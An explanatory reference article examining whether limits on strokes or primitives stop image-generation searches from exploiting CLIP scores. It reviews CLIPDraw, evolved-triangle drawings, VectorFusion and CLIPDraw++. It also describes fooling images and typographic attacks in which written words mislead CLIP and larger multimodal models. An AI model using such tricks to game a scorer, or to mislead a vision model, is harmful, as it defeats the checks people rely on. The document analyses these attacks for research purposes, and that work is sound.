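# Stroke budgets and primitive counts as regularizers against exploiting CLIP scores

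## CLIP scores, exploitation and what a stroke budget limits

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns images into vectors and the other does the same for text, and training gives matching images and captions similar vectors. The similarity between an image's vector and a text's vector, called the CLIP score, roughly measures how well the image fits the text. People use it to search image collections and grade captions. They also use it to generate images, with a program that starts from a random image and repeatedly changes it to raise its score against a text.

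Programs that optimize an image for its CLIP score can produce one that scores very well but looks like static or tangled texture. One proposed remedy is a stroke budget, a cap on the number of pen strokes, triangles or other simple shapes in the image. The hope is that a program with only sixteen strokes has to use them to outline the subject. The cap would then act as a regularizer, a restriction that keeps an optimization away from solutions that only score well. It is hard to establish whether the cap has this effect, because systems that draw with few strokes often have other safeguards too.

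### From a picture and a sentence to one number

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. In the version known as ViT-B/32, the image network accepts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and puts out 512 numbers, and the text network puts out 512 numbers for a sentence. Write g(x) for the vector of image x and f(c) for the vector of text c. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

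score(x, c) = g(x) · f(c) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖f(c)‖)

Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) reports that real pairs generally score between about 0 and 0.4, and it multiplies the cosine by 2.5 to spread the scores over a more natural range. The figures here omit that factor. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) reports scores between 0.27 and 0.33 for ten famous paintings paired with their own titles. An image of random noise scored at most 0.18 on the same titles.

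The low ceiling comes from what the training rewards. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs. For every image, the loss compares the score s of the right caption with the scores of all the captions in the batch:

loss = −log [ exp(s_right / τ) / Σ exp(s_j / τ) ]

A second term does the same for every caption against all the images. The temperature τ settles at 0.01, which multiplies every score by 100 before the exponential. Adding the same constant to all the scores leaves the fraction unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter, as *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes.

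A small difference in scores is enough to leave training almost nothing to gain from an image. Suppose the right caption scores 0.30 and each of the 32,767 wrong ones scores 0.15. The right caption's exponential is then e^15, or about 3.3 million, times as large as each wrong one's, and the fraction comes to 0.99. A right caption at 0.90 among wrong ones at 0.75 would give the same loss. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that image vectors and text vectors sit in separate regions, and called this the "modality gap". Its cause is still disputed. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, trace it to the loss at low temperatures, while *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) argues that temperature has no direct effect. Search engines built on CLIP work despite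 the gap because matching pairs still outscore mismatched ones, as *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) points out.

A CLIP score of 0.3 means that a picture matches the text better than the alternatives do, not that it is 30 per cent right. Ordinary pictures hardly ever reach the wide range of scores above 0.4.

### Raising the score without depicting the subject

The CLIP score measures how well a caption fits an ordinary picture reasonably well. Hessel and colleagues compared it with 17,000 expert ratings of photograph captions and found a rank correlation of 0.512, against 0.449 for SPICE, an established metric that needs human reference captions. When they swapped one noun phrase in a true caption ("bicycle" for "motorcycle", say), the true caption scored higher than the altered one 87.2 per cent of the time. But those photographs had not been optimized for a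 high CLIP score. A search selects images with unusually high scores, which favours images on which CLIP and a human viewer disagree.

This is a case of reward hacking, or exploitation. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as optimizing an imperfect proxy until performance on the true objective gets worse. Here the proxy is the CLIP cosine similarity, and the true objective is a picture of the subject.

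To exploit a CLIP score, a program computes how the score would change with each pixel value, adjusts all the values slightly to raise it, and repeats this a few hundred times. The calculation includes no measure of what a person would see. A colour image has 294 times as many values as its 512-number CLIP vector, so many different images share nearly the same vector. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) describes the images behind a single vector as a mixture of interpretable pictures and noise-like patterns. Plain pixel search usually ends at one of the noise-like patterns. Freiberger and colleagues made one unrecognizable image that scored about 0.54 on all ten painting titles, well above the paintings' own scores. *FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later raised the average on ten such titles to about 0.66.

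A search can also exploit CLIP with images that don't look like noise. It can use a shortcut, a feature that raises the score without depicting the subject, such as fur texture with no animal, one wheel repeated across the canvas, or the subject's name in letters. Fort and Whitaker had to subtract a second score, for the text "Optical Character Recognition", from the one they were maximizing to stop their images from spelling out the prompt.

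The distinction matters for stroke budgets because some shortcuts need far more strokes than others. A convincing texture may take hundreds of strokes, while writing the word CAT takes about six, fewer than most people would need to draw a good cat. A tight budget could plausibly prevent the texture shortcut and still allow the written word.

### Primitives, encodings and parameter counts

A primitive is a simple shape that a program uses to build an image. The encoding is the set of numbers that the search changes, together with the rule that turns them into an image. The numbers are pixel values in a pixel search, and coordinates, colours and widths in a drawing program.

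Many drawing programs use Bézier curves, smooth curves that a few control points determine. With four control points P₁ to P₄, the curve runs through the positions

B(t) = (1−t)³P₁ + 3t(1−t)²P₂ + 3t²(1−t)P₃ + t³P₄

as t goes from 0 to 1. It starts at P₁, ends at P₄, and bends toward the two points between them.

To improve a drawing, the program needs to find which way to move the points. It can use a differentiable renderer, which turns shapes into pixels in a way that lets gradients flow from the score back to the coordinates. *CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) optimizes its curves this way. An evolution strategy doesn't need gradients from the scorer. It perturbs the drawing's parameters at random, scores the results, and moves toward the changes that scored best. *Modern Evolution Strategies for Creativity* (Tian and Ha, 2021) uses a variant called PGPE, whose computation per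 step grows linearly with the number of parameters, while that of the better-known CMA-ES grows quadratically.

The encodings differ in size. Tian and Ha describe each triangle by the coordinates of its three corners, three colour values and a transparency. Frans and colleagues give each curve three to five control points, a thickness, a colour and a transparency. *Adversarial Doodles* (Nara and Matsui, 2023) uses one of the smallest encodings, laying one or three curves over a photograph to make a classifier mislabel it. The curves are black and have a fixed width, so only their control points can move.

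| Encoding | Numbers per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Colour image, 224 by 224 pixels | 3 per pixel | 150,528 |
| 50 triangles | 6 coordinates + 4 for colour and transparency | 500 |
| 16 coloured curves, four points each | 8 coordinates + 1 thickness + 4 for colour and transparency | 208 |
| 3 black curves, four points each | 8 coordinates | 24 |

Replacing an image's 150,528 pixel values with sixteen curves leaves a program 208 numbers to adjust, a reduction of more than 99.8 per cent. Because 208 is less than the 512 numbers in CLIP's vector, the program can no longer steer the image's vector in every direction, as it could with pixels. This restricts the search but doesn't by itself make the drawings legible, because the vectors still within reach could belong to scribbles.

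The space is also large by everyday standards. If each of the 24 coordinates in the last row can take 224 whole-number values, there are about 10^56 settings, and a search can easily reach some that no illustrator would choose.

Changing the form of an encoding can also favour legible images without reducing the number of parameters. Fort and Whitaker write an image as a sum of layers, from a single colour over the whole canvas up to a full grid of 224 by 224 pixels. The finest layer alone has as many parameters as a plain image, so the full encoding has more. In their side-by-side comparison, direct pixel search gave noise-like patterns. Augmentation (random shifts and noise before scoring) and an ensemble of several CLIP models added some structure, and adding the layered encoding to these gave a natural-looking picture. Comparing strokes with pixels changes both the form and the number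 of parameters, so a better picture from strokes doesn't show which change helped.

### Two strengths of the claim, and a test

Frans and colleagues make a weaker and a stronger claim for strokes. The weaker claim is that working with curves "biases" drawings toward simple shapes that people recognize, which amounts to saying that a stroke budget makes illegible drawings with high CLIP scores rarer. Later, they argue that details and textures are hard to achieve with sixteen strokes, so the drawings "will reveal the most basic forms that make up a visual concept". Taken to its limit, this stronger claim implies that a budget forces the drawing to be legible.

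A single sixteen-stroke scribble that outscores every good sixteen-stroke drawing would disprove the strong claim but not the weak one. The weak claim relies on such scribbles being rare, but rarity protects only against a search that samples more or less at random, which optimizers don't do. Even if only one image in a billion is an illegible high scorer, the program will find those images if the gradient leads to them.

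The following argument is this reference's own and does not appear in the works above. For a budget of k primitives, let L(k) be the best score of any legible image and I(k) the best score of any illegible one. Suppose that a program can hide unneeded primitives. Tian and Ha say that theirs can, since the number of triangles is an upper bound and the search may make some of them fully transparent. Even black curves of fixed width can be hidden by placing one exactly on top of another. Every drawing with k−1 primitives is then also available at budget k, so shrinking the budget can only remove images, and neither L(k) nor I(k) can rise as k falls.

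A perfect search returns the highest-scoring image that the budget allows, and that image is legible only when L(k) is greater than I(k). A smaller budget therefore helps such a search only if it lowers the best illegible score more than the best legible one, and there is no general reason why it should. At k = 0 the only image is a blank canvas, which is illegible. If a budget helps at all, it helps at intermediate values of k, where there are enough strokes to depict the subject but too few for the shortcuts.

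In an invented example, the best legible drawing of a subject scores 0.40 at 256 strokes and the best illegible one scores 0.45, so a perfect search returns the illegible drawing. At 16 strokes the scores fall to 0.33 and 0.30, and the search returns the legible drawing. At 3 strokes they are 0.22 and 0.25, and it returns the illegible one again. For other subjects, the higher-scoring drawing could switch between legible and illegible at different budgets, or never switch.

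L is the highest score that any legible image can reach, including one tuned for the score. Tuning may add a lot, so the 0.3 that ordinary photographs suggest is too low an estimate of L. An unrecognizable image that scores 0.54 shows that I is high without a budget, but not that L is lower.

Real searches take a limited number of steps and often stop at an image that no small change improves, even though a very different image would score higher. The result therefore depends on where the search starts. A program that begins with curves along the outline of a horse may stop at a legible horse even if I(k) exceeds L(k), and one that begins with random squiggles may stop at a squiggle even if L(k) is larger. Augmentation also changes the score itself, so L and I have to refer to the score after cropping and warping. To show that the budget made the drawings legible, an experimenter would need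 to vary k while holding the starting point, the augmentation and the scorer fixed, and then test whether people can read them.

### Checking whether an image is legible

The easiest check is a held-out scorer, a second model that took no part in the optimization. It catches images that depend on the peculiarities of one network. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) reports that images from unconstrained pixel search transfer poorly to other models. A held-out scorer misses weaknesses that the models share. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) collected 20 images on which ten image classifiers largely agreed with high confidence. They asked people to choose between the networks' label and the names of three objects with similar surface features. People picked the networks' label less often than the 25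 per cent expected from guessing. Those networks were older than CLIP and had learned from fixed categories, but the same risk applies to any pair of models with similar training.

A check with people can use a forced choice, in which viewers pick an image's subject from a few options, but the result depends heavily on those options. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) showed 200 people 48 patterns that an image classifier had labelled as familiar objects, each with the classifier's label and one random alternative. People chose the classifier's label 74 per cent of the time, though hardly anyone would call the images pictures of those objects. Dujmović and colleagues then took ten of the images and offered four labels. People agreed with the classifier on 49.8 per cent of trials when the alternatives were random, but on only 28.5 per cent, close to chance,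 when the alternatives were look-alikes. For example, the classifier called a glowing orange curve a volcano, which is a sensible guess when the other options are random objects but does not stand out when they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

The choice of statistic can also inflate such results. In another experiment, Zhou and Firestone asked people "What is this?" and let them choose from all 48 labels. They found that 90 per cent of participants agreed with the classifier more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the average agreement and got about 10 per cent, or fewer than five images out of 48. They also calculated that blindfolded participants would have scored 45 per cent by the original measure. The average share of images that people identify is the useful figure for judging a drawing program.

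Free naming, in which viewers name the subject unaided or from a very long list, is the closest test to the ordinary meaning of legibility. *SEVA* (2023), a collection of about 90,000 human and machine sketches, includes a related measurement of how often people's top answer is correct at different budgets of strokes or drawing time. Free naming tends to be too strict. Someone who writes "tower" under a drawing of the Eiffel Tower has recognized most of it but may still be marked wrong, so scores depend on the marking rule. For a prompt such as "happiness", the right answer is unclear.

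Free naming, like the other two checks, doesn't distinguish a picture of the subject from its written name. A viewer who sees the letters C-A-T will confidently answer "cat", and a second model that can read will give the image a high score. Naming tests therefore also need a question about whether the image shows the subject or spells it.

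## CLIPDraw: curves optimized to match a text prompt

Frans and colleagues made their claims about strokes when they introduced CLIPDraw, a program that turns a phrase into a drawing in coloured curves, guided only by the CLIP score. They released it in 2021 and published a revised paper the following year. CLIPDraw needs no training of its own and finishes a drawing in about a minute on a typical graphics processor. Its two safeguards against exploitation of the score are the restricted encoding and augmentation. Frans and colleagues also tested each safeguard without the other, which provides some evidence of what each contributes.

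### From random curves to a drawing

The user supplies a phrase, a number of curves and a number of steps. CLIPDraw computes the phrase's CLIP vector once and scatters the curves at random over a white canvas. It then repeats four operations:

1. The renderer turns the curves into pixels.
2. The program copies the picture several times and distorts each copy, first with a random change of perspective and then with a random crop, which it scales back up to full size.
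3. CLIP's image network converts the copies into vectors, and the program adds up their similarities to the phrase's vector.
4. The program computes how that sum would change with each control point, thickness, colour and transparency, and adjusts all of them slightly to raise it.

Write θ for all the numbers that describe the curves, R(θ) for the rendered picture, and A₁ to A_D for the random distortions of its D copies. Each step then lowers

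loss(θ) = − [ score(A₁(R(θ)), c) + … + score(A_D(R(θ)), c) ]

where c is the phrase. The program picks new distortions at every step but never adds or removes a curve. In one run that Frans and colleagues show, the curves first gathered into star shapes across the canvas and only later formed a large spaceship. The starting curves and the distortions are random, so a second run on the same phrase can end in a different drawing.

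The distortions are meant to prevent exploitation. An image can raise its score through details that work only at one exact position on the canvas. Shifting the crop by a few pixels removes their effect but leaves the outline of a cat recognizable. The type of distortion seems to matter little, since Frans and colleagues (2022) report trying several and seeing no noticeable difference.

### Curves, pixels and augmentation compared

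The 2021 comparison ran four methods on the same phrases for 250 steps each. The first was CLIPDraw with 256 curves, augmented with 8 distorted copies of the drawing. The second adjusted the pixels of a 224 by 224 image directly, with the same augmentation. The third changed only the input vector of BigGAN, a network already trained to generate natural images. The fourth was CLIPDraw without augmentation. The 2022 paper added VQGAN, another image generator, and reported scores for seven phrases with ten runs each. Those scores are averages over 64 distorted copies of each finished image.

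| Method | Average score over the seven phrases | Result, as Frans and colleagues describe it |
|---|---|---|
| 256 curves with augmentation | 0.43 | Recognizable simple drawings, often with the subject repeated |
| 256 curves without augmentation | 0.25 | Nonsense to a human viewer |
| Pixels with augmentation | Unreliable | Interesting textures, no composition |
| BigGAN | 0.33 | Detailed images, usually of a single object |
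| VQGAN | 0.40 | Detailed images, usually of a single object |

The printed pixel scores are unusable. Five of the seven phrases have the same score, 0.385 ± 0.009, and the score for a sixth repeats CLIPDraw's own figure, which looks like a copying error.

Without augmentation, the curves scored highly on the undistorted canvas being optimized but badly on distorted copies. For a sheep wearing a top hat, their average score on those copies was 0.215, against 0.434 for curves optimized with augmentation. So using curves alone did not stop the search from finding illegible drawings that scored highly. Augmentation alone was not enough either, because the pixel search used it and still produced textures. The 2022 paper concludes that simple augmentation "is enough" to get recognizable images out of CLIP, but that holds only if the image is drawn with curves.

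A likely explanation is that each safeguard blocks exploits that the other allows. Random cropping hardly penalizes textures, since fur looks like fur in any crop, but smooth strokes make fine fur difficult to draw. Smooth strokes can still form a tangle that raises the score from one exact viewpoint, and cropping removes that advantage. Nobody tested this explanation directly.

The comparison provides much less evidence about the effect of a stroke budget, because every curve drawing in it had 256 curves. Counting the four control points, color, opacity and width of each curve, the search could adjust 3,328 numbers, more than six times the 512 in CLIP's vector. The improvement therefore came from using curves at all, since their number was not tightly capped. Frans and colleagues don't report a run with sixteen curves and no augmentation, which would test the budget more directly. If a low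 budget regularizes the search on its own, those drawings should be legible.

CLIPDraw's optimized drawings had average CLIP scores from 0.376 for a cat to 0.507 for a watercolour of a firetruck, while ordinary image-caption pairs rarely exceed 0.4. The best legible score, L, must therefore be well above the scores of ordinary photographs, at least at 256 strokes and if we trust legibility judgements from people who knew the prompts.

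Augmentation may also encourage repetition. Given the prompt "a realistic painting of a sailboat", CLIPDraw drew many sailboats. Random cropping could explain this, because a canvas full of boats has a boat in every crop. The CLIP score also does little to penalize the extra boats. *SVG-Score* (2026) tested CLIP on vector graphics and found that changing the numbers or spatial relations in a caption barely changed the score. A low cap on strokes should help, since sixteen strokes are too few to draw many boats.

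### Fewer strokes

Frans and colleagues tested the effect of the stroke limit on a single prompt, "The Eiffel Tower". With 16 strokes, the program drew the tower as a few straight lines. With 32 and 64 strokes, the tower had a square base and triangular scaffolding, and higher counts added background colours and lighting. They use this series as evidence that a drawing with few strokes can show only basic forms.

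The series shows that CLIPDraw can produce a legible drawing with 16 strokes for one subject, the Eiffel Tower, which is an easy one with a famous outline made of straight struts. Frans and colleagues judged the drawings by eye, knew what they depicted, and say that they picked most of the paper's examples to illustrate a point. Every drawing was also made with augmentation, so even a series without these problems could not have isolated the effect of the stroke cap.

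Kevin Bjorke, who adapted CLIPDraw for his own pictures, had more mixed results. In *Differentiable Scratches* he shows a sparse drawing of a motorcycle leaning into a turn and admits that viewers may not be able to see it. He also noticed that in dense drawings the program hardly moves the strokes and mostly changes their colours, rather like a pixel search on a coarse, irregular grid. With few strokes, recolouring cannot produce a picture, so the program has to move the lines. This supports the weaker claim that a stroke budget pushes the search towards shapes, though the motorcycle suggests that the shapes may still be hard to read.

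Jain, Xie and Abbeel (2022) tested CLIPDraw more systematically in *VectorFusion*, where they compared it with a rival system they had built. They ran CLIPDraw on 128 captions at three stroke counts. They then computed each drawing's CLIP score against all 128 captions and counted a success when the right caption scored highest. Random guessing would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. They repeated the scoring with two models, CLIP L/14, which is closely related to the model that guides CLIPDraw, and OpenCLIP H/14, an open-source version of CLIP. OpenCLIP H/14 is the better held-out scorer because it was trained on a different dataset.

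| Strokes | Success with CLIP L/14 | Success with OpenCLIP H/14 | Drawings lost between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 58.6% | 47.7% | 14 |
| 64 | 85.2% | 77.3% | 10 |
| 128 | 73.4% | 67.2% | 8 |

OpenCLIP matched 61 of the 128 drawings to their captions at 16 strokes and 99 at 64 strokes. Cutting the budget from 64 strokes to 16 made the drawings much harder for a second model to identify. The drop in matches from 64 to 128 strokes is smaller and could be partly chance, but it is consistent with a budget working best at some intermediate value.

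The last column is more direct evidence about exploitation, because a drawing that succeeds with OpenAI's model but fails with the held-out one probably succeeded partly because of quirks in OpenAI's model. Slightly more drawings were lost this way at 16 strokes than at 128, whereas fewer should have been lost if a low budget prevented exploitation. The differences amount to a handful of drawings, and weak drawings can easily switch from success to failure, so this doesn't prove that small budgets make exploitation worse, but it doesn't support the idea that they reduce it.

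Jain and colleagues call CLIPDraw's CLIP scores artificially high and its drawings messy next to their own. At 64 strokes, though, CLIPDraw scored 77.3 per cent with the held-out model, compared with 69.5 per cent for the basic version of VectorFusion, which starts from random shapes and takes its guidance from an image generator. Either the held-out model shares some of CLIP's weaknesses or the drawings are messy but identifiable.

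People have judged CLIPDraw's output in at least one study, although not in a way that settles this. In *StyleCLIPDraw*, Schaldenbrand, Liu and Oh (2022) compared their method for drawing a phrase in the style of a sample picture with using CLIPDraw and then restyling the result in a separate program. They used 22 phrases and 8 styles, and for each combination kept the best of four drawings by CLIP score. When 139 participants saw the phrase and chose the drawing that fitted it better, 52.1 per cent of the answers favoured the restyled CLIPDraw drawing and 24.3 per cent the new method. Another 14.4 per cent said that both fitted equally well, and 9.1 per cent that neither fitted.

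People who knew the phrase mostly accepted CLIPDraw's drawings as pictures of it. This is much easier than naming a drawing without being given a phrase, because someone who has just read "A sheep wearing a top hat" can find a sheep in a tangle that would otherwise mean nothing to them. Schaldenbrand and colleagues also wrote simple phrases for the study, after captions of real photographs proved too complex in a pilot. The study did not vary the number of strokes.

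### Written words

CLIPDraw can also raise its score by writing words into the drawing. In "Yeti taking a selfie", letters resembling "Yeti" appear in the top right corner. The words "third" and "eye" are scattered across the drawing for "Third Eye", and the drawing for "Hashtag" contains the word many times. The prompt "What do you look like, CLIPDraw?" produced a smiling face followed by something close to "CLIPDRAW". Bjorke describes a habit of "signing" pictures in the corners, often with English words from the prompt and occasionally with an unexpected word such as "Vincent".

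Neither of CLIPDraw's safeguards prevents it from writing words in the image. Letters are made of strokes, so they are easier to draw with curves than to assemble from pixels. A word also stays readable after a small change of perspective or a moderate crop. Frans and colleagues report that the generators in the comparison, BigGAN and VQGAN, could not write text because the search was limited to the natural images these networks produce.

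Frans and colleagues tried to suppress the writing with a negative prompt n, a phrase that the drawing should not match. The program then maximizes

score(x, c) − 0.3 · score(x, n)

With "Words and text" as the negative prompt, the "Hashtag" drawing contained fewer words and showed a set of faces like those on social media. However, Frans and colleagues report that many negative prompts had almost no effect. They looked for one that would improve drawings in general, such as "a low-quality drawing", but found none.

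Written words raise a drawing's CLIP score because CLIP can read text in images. Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2021 that sticking a handwritten label on an object makes CLIP classify it as the thing named on the label, a result that *Not What You Asked For* (2026) recounts in a study of household robots. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) traced this behavior to the training data. They ran text-recognition software over LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion images and captions from the web, and found text in 54.6 per cent of the images. Captions for book covers, posters and advertisements tend to repeat the printed text, so a network can match these images to their captions by reading, without recognizing any objects.

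Lin and colleagues also printed single words on blank backgrounds and scored each image against the word it showed. OpenAI's CLIP gave these images an average score of 0.317, close to the 0.322 it gave text-free LAION images paired with their captions. LAION had already excluded pairs scoring below 0.28, so the printed words scored about as well as real images that match their captions well by CLIP's measure. OpenCLIP, which was trained on LAION, gave the words 0.368.

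This is a problem for the stroke budget, because even a tight budget leaves room for a short word. Longer words take more strokes, but Lin and colleagues found that CLIP also responds to them more strongly. These words were all in printed type, and shaky letters made of curves may well score lower.

Handwriting can also mislead CLIP models. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of objects next to sticky notes bearing an unrelated handwritten word, such as "taxi" beside a clock. They asked 99 CLIP-like models to choose between the object and the word. Accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower than on the same photographs with the writing covered up. Replacing the handwriting with printed type increased the fall to 36 points. OpenAI's models did worst. Its L/14 model dropped from 99.1 to 40.1 per cent, so it chose the word more often than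 the object. A version of SigLIP, a later model that Google trained with a different loss, dropped from 99.2 to 81.4 per cent.

The weakness persists in 2026. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested five OpenCLIP models of different sizes, which averaged 81.5 per cent on ordinary photographs and between 45.6 and 57.7 per cent on four sets of images with misleading words. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that larger systems combining an image network with a language model can inherit the problem. The strongest of these systems resist it much better. In Westerhoff and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4 lost about 8 points and GPT-4o about 3, and newer models have since succeeded both.

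These results weaken the held-out check in *VectorFusion*. OpenCLIP H/14 scored only 63.0 per cent on the photographs with handwritten notes, so it is also influenced by text in images. Any prompt words in CLIPDraw's drawings would have helped the drawings pass the check.

A scorer that does not respond to written words would prevent the shortcut more reliably than a cap on strokes. Lin and colleagues trained one on 100 million LAION images in which their software had found no text, and its average score for bare words was only 0.163. It recognized 52.6 per cent of objects on a standard photograph test, against 63.3 per cent for OpenAI's model, which was trained on four times as many images. Without retraining, Liu and colleagues located the attention heads, small units inside the network, that respond to text. Blocking these heads from processing the image raised accuracy on the misleading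 images to between 70 and 82 per cent and lowered it by one point on ordinary photographs. Neither group used its model to guide a drawing program. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a parser that rejects any drawing containing a text element, but such a rule cannot stop curves from forming letters.

### Circles, lines and semicircles

A budget can limit the kind of primitive as well as the number. Mathur, Marjit and colleagues argue in *CLIPDraw++* that Bézier curves can take far more forms than any sketch needs. In their program, every primitive starts as a straight line, a circle or a semicircle, with two to four control points and a fixed width and colour. The search moves the control points and changes the opacity. The final shapes can differ quite a bit from the initial ones, and circles often become parts of trees.

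The program differs from CLIPDraw in many other ways. It first uses Stable Diffusion, a network trained to generate images from text, to make a picture of the phrase. It then samples 32 points from the areas of that picture that Stable Diffusion associated with a chosen word, such as "motorcycle". It divides the canvas into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and places one primitive of each type in every square that contains a point, which gives at most 96 primitives. The search then maximizes the sum of the drawing's similarity to the phrase, weighted by 0.6, and its similarity to the generated picture, weighted by 0.9. All the primitives start faint, and the search darkens the useful ones.

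At every step the program also leaves out a random 5 per cent or so of the primitives. Mathur and colleagues borrowed the idea from dropout, a standard technique that temporarily switches off random units while a neural network trains. They use it to make every primitive contribute, so that no stray marks are left over. It resembles augmentation more than a budget, because a high score that depends on the exact arrangement of all the strokes will be lost when some of them are removed. When the program left out 10 per cent, some of the drawings came out incomplete.

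CLIPDraw++, which draws with simple shapes, scored 0.42 on BLIP, an image-text model that was not used in the optimization, while CLIPDraw scored 0.26. Most of this advantage probably comes from having a finished picture to match rather than from the simple shapes. In the same table, VectorFusion and SVGDreamer, which draw under the guidance of an image generator, scored 0.39 and 0.41. CLIPasso and CLIPascene, which use CLIP to turn a given image into a sketch, scored 0.28 and 0.26. The three systems with a generator, including CLIPDraw++, all scored far higher than the three without one, even though VectorFusion draws with Bézier curves.

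Mathur and colleagues tested the shapes separately by putting Bézier curves into their own program and leaving everything else the same. In the examples they show, the drawings were noisier and had lower CLIP scores, but CLIP is also the model that the program optimizes. They also varied the number of primitives in each square. Very few gave abstract drawings, three or four of each type gave more detail, and adding more brought no reliable improvement. They judged this by eye and did not ask outside viewers to name the drawings. The failures they list include "An angry woman staring at coworker", in which the woman may not look angry or seem to be staring at anyone.

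## Evolved triangles scored by CLIP

Tian and Ha released their triangle program in 2021, a few months after CLIPDraw. Like CLIPDraw, it maximizes a picture's CLIP score under random crops, but it builds the picture from transparent triangles and searches with an evolution strategy instead of gradients. The results resemble bold abstract paintings. The small number of triangles may not be the only reason, because the program also restricts the picture in three other ways and the search method may make exploitation harder.

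### How the search moves the triangles

The user supplies a text and a number of triangles, N. Each triangle has ten parameters, so the search adjusts 10N numbers, and it does so for 2,000 steps. The method, PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration), keeps a current best guess μ, which is a list of all 10N numbers. At each step it draws a set of random changes ε₁ to ε_m, scores the picture with each change added and with the same change subtracted, and moves μ toward the better side:

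change in μ ∝ Σ [ s(μ + ε_i) − s(μ − ε_i) ] · ε_i

Suppose that shifting one triangle left and making another redder gives a score of 0.31, while the opposite changes give 0.29. The guess is then updated by moving the first triangle slightly left and making the second slightly redder. A companion method called ClipUp sets the size of the move, which does not depend on how large the score differences were. ClipUp also carries over some momentum from earlier steps and caps the size of each move.

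This search is efficient by the standards of evolutionary art. Tian and Ha also used it to copy pictures, scoring each copy by its pixel-by-pixel difference from the original. With 50 triangles and 10,000 steps, it matched the *Mona Lisa* to 99.62 per cent, against 97.23 per cent for an older evolutionary method that hobbyists had used for the same task. The older method was still behind after 56 times as many steps.

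### Crops, noise and faint triangles

Tian and Ha write that they had to make three further decisions to get the program to work reasonably well with CLIP. They present these as practical fixes, but each could block a shortcut even if the number of triangles were unlimited.

They average the score over random crops of the picture, as CLIPDraw does, to prevent overfitting and stabilize the search. Freiberger and colleagues found that their fooling images, whose effect was spread over the entire canvas, were vulnerable to cropping and to having parts covered.

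They also draw the triangles over random noise instead of a white canvas to treat the uncovered areas as unknown, so a picture can't depend on any particular value there. The noise also hides faint detail. With the opacity limit described below, one triangle can shift the average brightness beneath it by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the noise in a single pixel typically varies by about 0.26. If each pixel has its own noise, a lone triangle has to cover roughly 27 pixels before its effect on average brightness equals that of the remaining noise. The noise would therefore hide the fine speckle that pixel searches use freely.

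The last decision was to cap each triangle's opacity at 0.1, so that triangles in front don't hide the ones behind. This makes any crisp mark expensive. If n such triangles overlap, together they cover

1 − 0.9ⁿ

of what lies beneath, so a shape that is 90 per cent solid takes 22 triangles. Writing CAT in six strokes of that solidity would take 132. With 50 triangles the strokes could still be about 57 per cent solid, which may well be readable, so the cap raises the price of writing without ruling it out.

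Tian and Ha don't show results with any of these constraints removed. But they say the program needed them, which suggests that triangles alone did not give good enough pictures. This is some evidence against the stronger claim for budgets. CLIPDraw's curves also failed without augmentation.

### From 10 to 200 triangles

Tian and Ha evolved images for six texts, using 10, 25, 50 and 200 triangles. The texts ranged from "Self" and "Human" to a long sentence about Google's headquarters. They report that the program handled up to 50 triangles well and that the number of triangles sets the balance between abstraction and detail. Results with 200 triangles were mixed. The image of the headquarters improved, but the one for "A picture of Tokyo" came out poorly.

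The opacity cap ties the number of triangles to the contrast a picture can have, so this series is hard to interpret as a test of a budget. The last two columns below follow from the formula for overlapping triangles.

| Triangles | Parameters | Most of the noise they can cover at any point | Separate shapes they can make 90% solid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 65% | 0 |
| 25 | 250 | 93% | 1 |
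| 50 | 500 | 99.5% | 2 |
| 200 | 2,000 | Nearly 100% | 9 |

With 10 triangles, at least a third of the noise shows through everywhere in the pictures that CLIP scores. Going from 200 triangles to 10 therefore removes about a third of the possible contrast as well as most of the shapes. If the pictures become simpler or harder to exploit, either change could be the reason. Ten of these translucent triangles are also a much tighter limit than ten opaque ones or 16 of CLIPDraw's curves.

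N is also only an upper bound on the number of visible triangles, since the search can make some fully transparent. A picture made with a budget of 200 could show only 50, and Tian and Ha don't report how many remained visible.

Any arrangement of 50 triangles is also available at 200, so the best possible score can't be lower at 200. When the program copied pictures, its score rose with every increase in N. For the *Mona Lisa*, it rose from 98.02 per cent with 10 triangles to 99.80 per cent with 200. In the poor Tokyo run, the search must have either got stuck at a low score or found a high-scoring picture that doesn't look like Tokyo.

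Only the second would be exploitation. The CLIP scores of the pictures at 50 and 200 triangles would help to tell the two apart, but Tian and Ha don't report them. They suspect that the search had trouble combining so many overlapping triangles, which would mean it got stuck. The poor picture at 200 triangles could also be bad luck. They ran each text four times with 50 triangles and got drastically different pictures, so one poor result at 200 is weak evidence of a trend.

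### Evolution against gradients

Tian and Ha also tried gradient search on the same task, using nvdiffrast, a differentiable renderer for triangles. Both searches used 200 triangles and the same crops, noise and opacity cap. The comparison therefore changes the search method while keeping the encoding fixed, which is rare among these systems. They report that both methods produced pictures that fit the text, but that evolution gave a clearer abstraction, with more distinct boundaries between shapes and objects.

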